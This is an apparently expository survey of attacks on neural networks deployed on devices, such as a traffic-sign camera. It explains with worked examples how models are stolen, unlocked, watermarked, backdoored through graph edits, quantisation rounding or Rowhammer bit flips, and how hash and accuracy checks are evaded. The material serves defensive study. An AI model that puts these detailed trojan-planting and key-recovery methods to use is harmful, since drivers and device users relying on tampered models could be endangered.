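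Encrypted memory can still leak information. Several server TEEs encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way every time, so an observer can tell when a value repeats without knowing what it is. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that Zhou and colleagues list, uses these patterns to steal model weights, and CipherSteal (2025) uses them to recover a model's inputs. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, which exploited the same weakness on current Intel and AMD servers. They extracted the keys that the servers use to sign attestations with a memory-bus probe that cost less than $1,000 to build.

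## Limiting what a stolen copy is worth

A determined attacker who captures a camera will probably extract something from it, so Oesch and colleagues advise owners to plan for extraction as well as resist it. An owner can lock the model to the camera's chip, give each camera a slightly different model, or mark the model so that a copy can be traced to its source.

### Locking a model to its chip

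Hardware locking makes a network compute correctly only with a secret key held in the device. An early design is HPNN (Hardware Protected Neural Network), by Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*. The owner chooses some of the network's neurons and gives each one a key bit K, which is 0 or 1. The chip then computes

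ReLU((−1)ᴷ(w·x + b)),

so a key bit of 1 reverses the sign of the neuron's sum. The owner trains the network with the key in place, and the weights adapt to it.

If the one-neuron network from earlier, 3·ReLU(2x − 4) + 1, has a key bit of 1, the camera's chip computes 3·ReLU(4 − 2x) + 1, which is 7 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 3. A thief who runs the file on an ordinary computer gets 1 and 7 instead. Chakraborty and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 73% to 80% without the key, and that the locked model resisted repair by further training.

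The weakness of this design is that a thief with the file lacks only one bit per locked neuron. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), recovered those bits by querying a working device that returns scores. Reversing a neuron's sign does not move its threshold, so the thief can find the threshold from the stolen weights. In the example it is at x = 2. The thief asks the device for its output there and a small step to either side:

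| Input | Output if K = 0 | Output if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 1.6 | 1 |

The side on which the output changes gives the key bit. In a larger network, the attack calculates a change to the input that affects only one neuron in the layer. Where no such change exists, it treats the unknown bits as adjustable numbers between −1 and 1, trains them to match the device's outputs and rounds the results. It then checks each layer by looking for the next layer's bends where they should be if the recovered key is correct.

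The attack found every key bit in all 12 tests. The table gives the results for the longest keys. "Wrong keys" is the average accuracy with 16 random keys.

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, wrong keys | Queries | Time at 30 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, digits | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 15 seconds |
| LeNet, digits | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 49 seconds |
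| ResNet-18, animals and vehicles | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 68 minutes |
| Vision transformer, animals and vehicles | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 53 minutes |

Locking 196 neurons barely affected the two larger networks, so a thief would hardly need the key to use them. An owner would probably have to lock a much larger share of the neurons to get the drops that Chakraborty and colleagues report. A thief who recovers the key can multiply w and b by −1 wherever K is 1, which gives an ordinary network that runs on any hardware.

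The attack compares scores, so it would not work in this form on a camera that displays only the label "stop". Li and colleagues did not test a version that uses only labels. They expect their attack to extend to locks that multiply by other numbers or alter single weights, and suggest building the key into the accelerator's arithmetic circuits instead. In *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, Pasquini (2020) had already used white-box access to extract key bits from another key-based network.

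Oesch and colleagues point out that a lock may stop someone from copying the file but not from recovering usable weights or continuing to query the device. HPNN has no effect on a thief who trains a surrogate on the camera's outputs or tests stickers on the camera itself.

A lock can also tie a model to an app. MMGuard, described in the survey by Huang and colleagues, derives a key from the app's signature and prevents a modified model from running. It worked automatically for 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up. But the checks run in the app's own code, where an attacker can instrument or remove them.

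### Giving each device a different model

Per-device variants are meant to stop an attack built on one camera from working on the others. An owner can produce variants by training with different random starting weights, data or architectures, but retraining for every customer would cost too much. VeilNN and the related method described earlier therefore modify a finished model.

Two models can have completely different weights and the same weaknesses. Reordering and rescaling a network's neurons, for example, changes none of its answers, including those to adversarial examples. What matters is the angle θ between the models' gradients. If an attacker makes a small change of size ε along the captured model's gradient, another model's score changes by about

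ε‖g‖cos θ,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the other model's gradient. Suppose a sticker lowers the "stop" score by 10 points on the captured camera. On another camera with an equally long gradient and cos θ = 0.6, it lowers the score by 6. If "stop" was leading by 5 points, both cameras misread the sign. Separately trained models often share weaknesses in this way, probably because they learn to rely on similar colours and edges.

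Zhang and colleagues also use this angle in their mathematical argument for VeilNN. They bound an attack's success rate on a second variant by a constant times cos θ, and assume small changes to each layer's singular values (how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions). If no singular value changes by more than 10%, their formula gives a cos θ of at least 0.98, so the bound falls by at most about 2%. The protection they measured must come mainly from something else, such as larger changes or the splitting and merging of layers.

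Other researchers have trained groups of models to have different gradients or features so that the group is robust when its members vote together. Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question whether such training protects a fleet in which each device runs only one member.

One proposal is to test the fleet directly. A tester would extract the models from one or more devices, build an attack that works on all of them, and try it on devices not used to build it. The tester would repeat this with more captured devices and report how the success rate rises. Each model would also need to be reasonably robust on its own, since variety across the fleet doesn't protect against an attack tailored to the captured camera.

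The number of captured devices matters even if attacks never transfer between variants. Suppose an owner ships 20 variants in equal numbers. An attacker who buys k cameras at random can expect to hold the variants used by a share

1 − 0.95ᵏ

of the fleet. That is 5% for one camera, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Giving every camera its own variant avoids this overlap, but the owner then has to validate and update every variant, and an inspector who has examined one camera has not examined the others.

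### Marks in weights and in answers

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner show that a suspect model is a copy, but it cannot stop anyone from using the model in private. It may help against a competitor who sells cameras that run the copied model, but not against an army that studies a captured drone and never shows anyone the result.

Uchida and others (2017) hid a string of bits in the weights. For each bit, the owner keeps a secret list of numbers, multiplies the weights by them and adds up the results. A positive sum means 1 and a negative sum means 0. With weights (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and secret numbers (1, 1, −1), the sum is 0.1, so the bit is 1. During training, a penalty pushes each sum to the correct side of zero.

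A thief can disturb such a mark without harming the model. Reordering the weights to (0.1, −0.2, 0.4) gives a sum of −0.5, which changes the bit to 0. The owner may be able to restore the order by comparing the copy with the original, but only if they can read the copy's weights. If the thief has sealed the model, the owner, like an inspector, can only query it.

Adi and others (2018) put the mark in the model's answers. The owner trains the model to give chosen answers to secret inputs, such as "no entry" for a particular abstract picture. To test a suspect camera, the owner shows it the secret pictures and counts how many of the expected answers it gives. The mark is technically a trojan planted by the owner.

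### How many matches are enough

An unrelated model will sometimes give an expected answer by chance. Suppose the camera distinguishes 50 signs, and the owner chose the answers to 20 secret pictures at random. An unrelated model matches each one with probability p = 1/50, or 2%. The chance of at least m matches is

P = Σ C(20, i) pⁱ(1 − p)²⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from m to 20,

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 20. The table also shows what happens if the unrelated model is biased towards the expected answers and matches 10% of them.

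| Matches required | False accusation if p = 2% | If p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 of 20 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 23 |
| 8 of 20 | 1 in 380 million | 1 in 2,400 |

Five matches might convince an owner who suspects one competitor, but an app store that checks 100,000 unrelated models would make about four false accusations at that threshold. With eight matches, it would have about a 1 in 3,800 chance of making even one. But if p is really 10%, the eight-match rule would produce about 42 false accusations, so the owner should measure p on models known to be unrelated.

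A model with only two possible answers needs many more secret inputs, because even 20 matches out of 20 happen by chance about once in a million tests. The calculation also assumes that matches are independent, which is false if all the pictures carry the same pattern and an unrelated model misreads it. The owner must also fix the inputs and answers before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise, a dishonest accuser could search a rival's model for unusual answers and present them as a watermark. Depositing a dated hash of the secret inputs and answers would guard against this.

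### Marking models in finished apps

Owners usually add a watermark during training, but many app developers lack the expertise to do this. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that app stores watermark the models in finished apps. This is difficult because mobile model files are read-only and do not support gradients.

THEMIS first extracts the model from the app. Using the published description of the file format, it rebuilds the model in a form that software can edit. It then adds a small pattern to pictures of one class and runs them through the model. For those pictures, the last layer computes

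T = XW + b,

where each row of X holds the layer's input for one picture and each row of T holds the resulting scores. THEMIS swaps the score of the true class with that of the chosen wrong class, which gives T′, and solves for new weights:

W′ = X⁺(T′ − b).

X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose inverse, which gives the best fit when there is no exact solution. THEMIS computes the new weights without gradients, then writes them into the model and rebuilds the app.

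If the store has no suitable pictures, THEMIS starts with AI-generated ones and labels them with the model's own predictions. The table shows results for three image classifiers on four datasets. The success rate is the share of pictures with the pattern that the model assigns to the chosen wrong class.

| Original data available | Success rate | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% to 90% | 3.5 to 12.8 points |
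| One tenth | 87% to 95% | 1.9 to 6.7 points |
| All | 93% to 99% | 0.1 to 0.9 points |

The largest loss was on road signs, where one model's accuracy fell from 88.06% to 75.30%, which would be unacceptable in a car. The researchers set the threshold for claiming ownership at 40% after comparing 100 marked models with 100 clean ones. Eight matches out of 20 is also 40%, but the odds in the earlier table do not apply here because THEMIS uses one pattern for all the pictures.

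The researchers also tried THEMIS on 403 Google Play apps and watermarked 327 of them, or 81%. The failures came from apps that resisted repackaging or used unfamiliar decryption. In one traffic-sign app, the watermark made the model read a stop sign with a particular pattern on it as "go straight". Anyone who learned the pattern could use it against drivers. An inspector who found this behaviour could not tell from the model alone whether it was a watermark or an attack. An owner could reduce the danger by using secret inputs that would never appear on a road.

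### Removing a mark

To test whether a thief could remove the mark, Huang and colleagues trained surrogates on the marked models' answers. With all the original data available, the success rate fell from between 93% and 99% to between 83% and 94%, still far above the threshold. The surrogates' rates are surprisingly high, given how often Jagielski and colleagues' surrogates disagreed with the original on unusual inputs. A thief who queries the camera only with ordinary road signs might well get a surrogate with a weaker mark.

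The researchers did not test fine-tuning (further training on ordinary pictures) or pruning (removing less important parts of the network), because the deployed file does not allow either. But THEMIS itself makes the file editable, and a thief could use a tool like REOM to get gradients. The mark is in the last layer, which a thief could retrain with relatively little data, so these untested attacks may be more effective than surrogate training.

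The thief can also leave the model alone and change the app around it. In a survey with the same lead author as THEMIS, Huang and colleagues warn that a thief could convert the model to another format, or filter its inputs and outputs, to disrupt the mark while preserving normal use.

### Tracing the leak to one device

A watermark shared by all cameras identifies the manufacturer. To find out which camera a stolen copy came from, the owner needs a different mark, or fingerprint, in each one. The owner can then revoke that camera's access to updates, but cannot recall the stolen weights. Per-device variants can serve as fingerprints if the owner keeps a record of them.

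Fingerprints are vulnerable to collusion, in which holders of several copies compare them. Suppose a manufacturer gives each of about a million cameras its own 20-bit fingerprint and stores each bit in a fixed group of weights. Two random fingerprints differ in about 10 bits. The holders of two cameras can find where their weights differ and set those 10 bits at random. The other 10 bits still match about 1,000 cameras, so the manufacturer cannot tell which two leaked. Nearly every 20-bit combination belongs to some camera, so the altered fingerprint will probably match the camera of an innocent customer.

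With five cameras, all the copies match in only about one bit in 16, which leaves the owner with almost no evidence. Longer fingerprints with built-in redundancy can resist collusion, but their length must grow roughly with the square of the number of colluders.

Fingerprints in a model's answers have a similar weakness. If the model in each camera responds to its own secret pictures, a thief can run models stolen from three cameras on every input and use the majority answer. Only one of the three gives the secret response, so the other two outvote it. This takes three times as much computation, but the thief does not have to find or remove any fingerprints.

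## Altering the model or the code around it

A tamperer wants to change what the sign-reading camera reports, preferably without anyone noticing. The attack can start in the same way as stealing a copy of the model, because someone who can turn a model file into an editable form can also save an altered version.

### Who can tamper, and when

Suppliers have the first opportunity to tamper with a model. If the owner starts from a downloaded model, or pays another company to quantise one, a trojan added at that stage ships with the product. Employees have similar access. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an intern at ByteDance who allegedly planted malicious code in the company's AI training system in 2024.

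Once an app is released, anyone can unpack it, alter it and offer the repackaged version for download. Some apps fetch their model after installation, and *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker who intercepts the download can substitute another model. On the device, malicious software can overwrite a model in shared storage or, with enough control of the system, change the weights in memory.

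Tampering with one's own device is much easier than tampering with someone else's. It benefits the attacker if someone else relies on the device's output, as a bank relies on liveness detection on a customer's phone. A driver who alters the model in their own camera, however, mostly endangers themselves. To harm other drivers, an attacker has to get the altered model into those drivers' cameras and then place the trigger where the cameras will capture it.

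Three simple checks catch some of this tampering. Comparing a file's hash with a trusted one reveals any change made since the trusted hash was recorded, but not a trojan that was already there. Comparing graphs shows whether two models contain the same operations, connected in the same way. An accuracy test runs the model on ordinary labelled pictures. An inspector who can only query the model can use only the accuracy test.

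### Adding a branch to the graph

DeepPayload leaves the original network intact and adds a small second network beside it. Both receive the camera's picture. The second network, a trigger detector, estimates the probability g that the trigger is present. A few ordinary operations then choose the output:

m = sign(ReLU(g − 0.5)), y = m·t + (1 − m)·f,

where f holds the original model's scores and t holds scores fixed by the attacker. If g is 0.9, m is 1 and the camera reports the attacker's answer. If g is 0.2, m is 0 and the original scores pass through unchanged.

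The attacker does not have to train the victim's model or know what it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained each detector separately, using five photographs of the trigger that they pasted into public pictures at random sizes, angles and brightness levels. The detector has 30,625 parameters, compared with 3.5 million in the smallest network they attacked, and it added less than 2 milliseconds to each run.

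Thirty volunteers then took photographs with and without three kinds of trigger. The 93.5% success rate reported in the abstract is the detector's accuracy across photographs with and without the easiest trigger, and the share of triggers it detected was lower.

| Trigger | Triggers detected | Accuracy, with and without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 81.0% |
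| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 78.5% |

Even the weakest trigger may be good enough for an attacker who can move closer and try again.

The researchers also ran the attack automatically on 116 Android apps and succeeded with 54, meaning that those apps still ran with the altered model. They demonstrated the trojan's effect in three apps. One read a stop sign with a sticker on it as "no stopping", another accepted a person holding a handwritten sign as somebody else, and a third identified a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

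Of the 62 failures, 34 came from apps that would not run after repackaging. The other 28 involved file formats, inputs or data types that the tool did not support. Li and colleagues consider support for these easy to add, which would raise the total to as many as 82 apps.

Comparing the model's file hash or graph with the original's would expose this attack. Without the original, an inspector who can read the file could still look for an unexplained path from input to output that bypasses the main network. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners at once, flagged none of the altered apps, probably because the scanners look for malicious code and the attack changes only the model.

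An accuracy test might also miss the trojan, because accuracy fell by only 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. But a tester could notice it by counting how often each answer appeared. The test used 2,000 pictures from 1,000 classes, so a typical answer should appear about twice. A fall of 1.4 points means that at least 28 pictures switched from the right answer to the attacker's, which would therefore appear about 30 times. A more precise trigger detector would make fewer false alarms, so the attacker's answer would stand out less.

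### Overwriting the weights

An attacker can change the weights instead of the graph. Most such attacks use gradients to choose which weights to overwrite. *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that this is unrealistic for someone attacking a finished product, and proposes a method that needs only the model's architecture.

The attacker trains a very narrow network that responds to the trigger and almost nothing else. The attacker then writes its weights over a thin chain of neurons running through the victim's model, disconnects the chain from the other neurons and connects its end to the chosen answer. A wide network loses only a few neurons per layer, so its ordinary answers change little. The trigger can be a physical object. The researchers warn that a computer virus could use this method to plant trojans in models on many users' devices.

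TYPHON, which Yujin Huang and others published in 2026, attacks mobile model files. According to a survey with the same lead author, the attack rebuilds the read-only model in a writable form, calculates malicious weights without training and writes them back. The new weights can add a trojan or reduce the model's general performance. THEMIS, the watermarking tool by some of the same researchers, edits weights in a similar way.

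According to Huang and colleagues, the main difficulty is finding the few weights that matter when the attacker has no gradients and must avoid spoiling the model's ordinary answers. Tools such as REOM, which recover gradients from mobile model files, should make that search easier.

A hash of the model detects an overwritten weight as readily as an added branch. Comparing graphs does not reveal an overwritten weight, so the inspector has to compare the weights themselves. An accuracy test would catch a clumsy edit but would probably miss one designed to preserve accuracy.

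### Trojans that appear during quantisation

Quantisation changes almost every weight slightly, and an attacker can plan for those changes. In a quantisation trojan, the trigger has no effect on the full-precision model but makes the 8-bit version misbehave.

Suppose that the camera reports "speed limit 80" instead of "stop" when the score

D = w·h − 2.8

is above zero. Here h measures how strongly a neuron responds to a yellow square: 10 if the square is on the sign and 1 if it isn't. The step size s is 0.1, so the converter must store w as a multiple of 0.1. It rounds w / s down and then adds R, which is either 0 or 1:

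q = ⌊w / s⌋ + R.

An honest converter picks whichever value of R gives the nearer multiple. The table shows the camera's answer when the yellow square is present.

| Original weight | Rounding | Stored weight | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | None | 0.26 | −0.2 | Stop |
| 0.26 | Nearest (up) | 0.3 | 0.2 | Speed limit 80 |
| 0.24 | None | 0.24 | −0.4 | Stop |
| 0.24 | Nearest (down) | 0.2 | −0.8 | Stop |
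| 0.24 | Forced up | 0.3 | 0.2 | Speed limit 80 |

Without the square, D is between −2.6 and −2.5 in every row, so the camera reads ordinary stop signs correctly.

The weight of 0.26 illustrates an attack by a supplier, who chooses a value that correct rounding will move across the threshold. A real network has no single decisive weight, but small errors can add up. Across 10,000 weights, random rounding errors mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 100 times the size of one error. If the attacker makes all the errors point the same way, the sum is 10,000 times the size of one error.

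In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) built such trojans by training a model with an ordinary trojan, then retraining it until the full-precision version no longer responded to the trigger. They limited how far the weights could change during retraining so that the quantised version kept the trojan. They tested three network designs on handwritten digits, everyday objects and road signs. After conversion with Google's or Meta's standard tools, the trigger worked almost every time.

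Four trojan detectors found nothing in the full-precision models, and two of them also missed the trojan after conversion. Google's team confirmed that adjusting its converter would not solve the problem, because the weakness comes from rounding a finished model and would affect any similar tool.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion removes the trojan. In the example, 0.26 is only 0.01 above the point where rounding changes direction, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would make it round down about 31% of the time. The same happens to many other weights, and the rounding errors no longer combine in the way the attacker planned.

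QURA, an attack by Chen and colleagues, manipulates how weights such as 0.24 are rounded. The owner's model is clean, but the attacker has tampered with the conversion software. Many converters use a small set of sample pictures to measure the typical range of values in each layer. QURA uses those pictures to design a trigger patch, then calculates which way each weight should round to favour the attacker's answer.

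QURA rounds a weight in that direction if doing so also suits ordinary accuracy. When the two goals conflict, it favors the trojan for a small share of the weights, choosing those that help the trojan most for the least loss of accuracy. It then adjusts the rounding of the remaining weights to protect accuracy. Adding noise to the weights beforehand would probably not help the defender, because the tampered software chooses the rounding after it receives the noisy weights.

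QURA works better with 4-bit weights than with 8-bit ones. Four bits divide the range of weights into 15 steps and eight bits divide it into 255, so each 4-bit step is 17 times as wide and each rounding choice moves a weight much further. On a VGG-16 image classifier with 100 classes, the trigger worked every time after 4-bit conversion and 83.61% of the time after 8-bit conversion. Accuracy was 0.86 and 0.39 percentage points lower, respectively, than with normal rounding. The attack was less effective on ResNet-18, but it made a small vision transformer give the attacker's answer almost every time, even at 8 bits.

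File hashes are a poor defence against either attack. Ma's downloaded model matches the supplier's hash because the supplier planted the trojan, and a newly converted model has no earlier hash to match. The graph looks like that of any converted model, and accuracy stays close to normal. Checking only the full-precision model is not enough, because the camera runs the converted one.

The owner can detect QURA by converting the original model again with a clean copy of the software, the same settings and the same sample pictures, then comparing the stored integers. Comparing them with simple nearest rounding is less conclusive, because some untampered converters also round some weights to the farther integer to preserve accuracy. Chen and colleagues built QURA on that technique.

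### Changing the code around the model

In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) altered the code that prepares pictures for the network in Android apps, without changing the models. Their attack overwrites the height, width or rotation recorded for each picture.

They collected 517 apps with TensorFlow Lite models, of which 320 used ML Kit, Google's package of ready-made vision features. Because these apps share the same preprocessing code, a few search rules were enough to find it, even where developers had obfuscated the names. They inserted their changes into 261 of the 320 apps (81.56%).

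The paper describes all 261 as successfully attacked, but it shows the effect on answers in only two. A false rotation value stopped one from detecting faces and the other from separating a person from the background. In a separate test on Google's sample app, larger height and width values slowed detection.

Every check on the model file would miss this tampering because the file is unchanged. A hash of the whole app would catch it, as would testing the complete app with real pictures. Users would probably notice too, because the attack has no trigger and spoils every picture.

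A subtler attacker could add a trigger. Sang and colleagues suggest altering the code that interprets the model's output, and a few lines there could replace "stop" with "speed limit 80" whenever a yellow square appeared. The camera as a whole would still pass an ordinary accuracy test. Encrypting the model or running it in a TEE would not prevent this if that code were left unprotected.

### Hidden malware and wasted energy

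*MalModel* (2024) describes a way to hide malicious software in a neural network's weights. A 32-bit weight occupies four bytes, and changing the last byte alters the weight by at most about 0.003%. A million weights could therefore hold a one-megabyte program with almost no effect on the model's answers. The weights are only data, so code in the app still has to reassemble the program and run it.

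This harm differs from a trojan's. The sign reader would still read signs correctly while the hidden program attacked other things on the device. In a real app, the researchers used the method to obtain text messages and screenshots. The published version of *MalModel* reports an accuracy loss as small as 0.35% and a delay of at most 39 milliseconds. The attack worked on 41% of the apps with on-device models, and VirusTotal flagged none of the results.

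A hash would reveal that the weights had been altered, but comparing graphs would not, and an accuracy test probably wouldn't either. Converting a 32-bit model to 8 bits should destroy the hidden program, because rounding discards the small differences that encode it. An 8-bit model also has much less room for a hidden program.

A supplier can instead make a model waste energy. Huang and colleagues describe how Wang and others altered the training pictures so that more of the network's neurons became active. Some accelerators save time and power by skipping zeros, and the extra activity left fewer to skip. Accuracy did not fall, so a tester would have to measure running time or power use to notice the attack. It may have no effect on an accelerator that does not skip zeros.

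### How realistic the attacks are

Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks depend on repackaging an app, which they consider impractical and detectable once the app is on somebody else's phone. The attacker has to get the repackaged app to the victim, and Sang and colleagues assume people will install it from third-party stores that seldom check for altered apps. DeepPayload's repackaging failed on 34 apps, which also supports the objection.

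Their objection about control of the input also applies to some triggers. BARWM, another attack in the survey, hides a different, invisible pattern in each picture. Such faint patterns are unlikely to survive being printed and photographed, so the attacker would normally have to edit the picture after the victim's camera had taken it. A sticker on a road sign avoids this difficulty because the camera can pick it up directly.

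Quantisation trojans avoid the repackaging problem as well. The owner converts the model, signs it and sends it to every camera as an official release, without knowing it contains a trojan. The attacker needs access to a supplier's model or the owner's conversion software, which may be hard to get, but a single successful attack puts the trojan on every camera.

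## Flipping bits in the stored weights

An attacker can also change a model without modifying its file. A bit-flip attack changes a few bits of the weights after the device has loaded them into memory. The model file in the sign-reading camera keeps its correct hash, and restarting the camera removes the changes.

### Why one bit can matter

Most 8-bit weights use a format in which the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A weight of 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the top bit changes it to 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, while flipping the lowest bit changes it to 4. With a step size of 0.02, the first flip moves the real weight from 0.10 to −2.46 and the second moves it to 0.08.

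A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit S, eight exponent bits that spell a number E, and 23 mantissa bits that hold a fraction m. Its value is

(−1)ˢ · (1 + m) · 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷.

For the weight 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to it.

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
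| Lowest mantissa bit | About 0.50000006 |

A weight between 1 and 2 has a stored exponent of 127, and flipping the exponent's top bit turns the weight into infinity or "not a number" (NaN). *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) wrongly gives the result for 1.5 as about 3.1 × 10³⁸. A single flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, so engineers have tended to consider quantised models sturdier.

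### How attackers flip bits

Rowhammer flips bits using software alone. A device's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away, so the chip recharges every row of cells about every 64 milliseconds. Reading one row repeatedly makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and a weak cell may lose its bit before the next recharge. The attacker's program needs no permission to read or write the row that changes. But weak cells are in different places on every chip, so the attacker has to find them and then get the operating system to put the model's weights there.

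Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, asked volunteers to run automated Rowhammer tests on their own computers and saw bit flips on 93 of 822 (11.3%). On more than half of the computers, the software could not work out how memory addresses correspond to rows, so the share of computers with weak cells may be much higher. However, the tests used a memory setting that an ordinary program usually cannot turn on.

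Someone who holds the device can cause faults with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse instead. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, opened the case of a small USB accelerator and fired single pulses at a sensitive spot on the chip. In tests on three image classifiers, 18% to 31% of the pulses cut accuracy from above 70% to below 5%, and it stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. Another 12% to 40% made the device hang. Pulses also worked while the accelerator was idle with a model loaded, so an integrity check at loading time would miss the damage.

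The pulses did not hit chosen bits. The accelerator has no documented way to read back its memory, so the pulses may have damaged instructions or settings rather than weights. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) examines how a fault can also trigger a trojan already in the model.

### Searching for the most damaging bits

Flipping bits at random usually achieves little, so most attacks use gradients to choose them. If a flip changes a weight by Δw, and g is the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight, the error changes by roughly

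ΔL ≈ g · Δw.

Suppose the weight of 5 from earlier has a slope of −0.3. Flipping its top bit changes the real weight by −2.56, so the formula predicts that the error will rise by 0.77. Flipping the next bit changes the weight by +1.28, which should reduce the error by 0.38. The formula is reliable only for small changes, so the attacker tries the most promising flips on sample pictures, keeps the most damaging one and repeats the search.

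*An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes an early search of this kind, which cut the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of 93 million bits. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would also achieve 0.1%. Like most early results, this one came from a simulation in which any chosen bit could be flipped.

A real attacker needs the exact weights, some suitable pictures, and a weak memory cell under every chosen bit. The last of these is a severe restriction. Suppose one cell in 100 million is weak, and the attacker has tested a gigabyte of memory. That is 262,144 pages (the 4 KB blocks in which the operating system hands out memory). Each page has one cell at the required position, so the chance that any of those cells is weak is about

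262,144 / 100,000,000 = 0.26%.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attack that must flip 28 specific bits has about a 2 × 10⁻¹¹³ chance of success. The odds are better in memory with more weak cells, but attacks that require many specific bits remain impractical.

### From ruined accuracy to a trojan

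A driver would soon notice a camera that misreads every sign, but probably not a trojan planted by bit flips.

In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) designed the first attack that plants a trojan by flipping bits in the stored weights. The attack uses gradients to find the neurons that most influence the attacker's chosen answer, then designs a trigger patch that makes those neurons respond strongly. It then adjusts the weights between those neurons and the chosen answer so that the network gives that answer for pictures with the patch and its usual answers for other pictures. The attacker flips the bits that differ between the old and new weights.

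Flipping 84 of the 88 million bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 that classifies small pictures of animals and vehicles made it assign 92% of pictures with the patch to the chosen class. The attacker needs the weights and a batch of 128 pictures, but not the training data. Rakin and colleagues assumed that Rowhammer could make these flips. Tol, Islam and colleagues criticised such assumptions as often unrealistic in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), and were the first to carry out a complete attack of this kind on real hardware.

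OneFlip, described by Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, needs only one bit flip in a 32-bit model. It looks for a positive weight whose exponent begins with 0 and has exactly one other 0. The weight 0.07, for example, has the exponent 01111011. Flipping the second 0 gives 01111111 and changes the weight to 1.12. Every suitable weight ends up with this same exponent, so the result is always between 1 and 2, which is large enough to affect the model but far below the 10³⁸ that would wreck it.

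The attacker then designs a trigger to suit the altered weight. If the neuron feeding that weight normally outputs 0.1, the flip raises its contribution from 0.007 to 0.112, which changes few of the model's answers. A trigger that pushes the neuron's output to 10 raises the contribution to 11.2. Across four image datasets, including one of road signs, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell by an average of 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) describes a similar attack on quantised models.

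### What real memory allows

An attack that needs only one bit flip can cause others, because hammering a row flips every weak cell in reach, including cells that hold other weights. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these extra flips by running earlier attacks on a desktop computer with three different memory modules. The table shows their results for OneFlip on VGG-16, which had 93.3% accuracy before the attack.

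| Memory module | Pages with weak cells | Trigger success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| B | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| C | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

An accuracy test would expose all three. The comparison may put OneFlip at a slight disadvantage, because OneFlip depends on fitting the trigger to the weight. Roy and colleagues used the same trigger size, trigger position and hammering settings for every attack.

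The ROBBIN attack starts from a map of the weak cells in a particular memory module. For each promising page of weights, it calculates the combined effect of all the flips in a candidate memory page. It keeps the page that helps the trigger most without pushing ordinary accuracy below a set limit. On all three modules tested, with both 8-bit and 32-bit models, the trigger worked about 90% of the time and ordinary accuracy stayed above 83%.

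Much of that 90% comes from the trigger itself, a patch covering about a tenth of the picture. When Roy and colleagues kept the weights of ResNet-20 out of the weak pages, the patch still produced the attacker's answer 62% of the time for the 8-bit model and 49% for the 32-bit one. They report the same rates for the patch on an unaltered model. The flips therefore added 33 and 41 percentage points, and they lowered ordinary accuracy by about five points, a drop that a careful owner could notice.

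### Attacks that do not need the weights

Encryption that prevents theft of a model may not prevent bit-flip attacks. Gradient search requires white-box access, but Abumandour and colleagues' CoarseHammer attack does not need the weights, their gradients or any images.

Bit-flip attacks can exploit the few numbers that a quantised model keeps at high precision. A layer in an 8-bit image classifier adds up its products in 32 bits, and the biases (the b in Wx + b) are usually 32-bit integers to match. Flipping a high bit of a bias can change it by more than a billion steps, compared with at most 128 for an 8-bit weight. The neuron's output is then stuck at its upper or lower limit for every picture, and the error passes to later layers. Language models often keep the numbers that rescale values between layers in floating point, which creates a similar weak point.

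In ResNet-18, one random bit flip in the high-precision numbers reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one in the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero. The 8-bit weights make up 90.3% to 99.8% of the bits in the image and audio networks tested, so flips scattered over the whole model nearly always hit those weights and do little harm.

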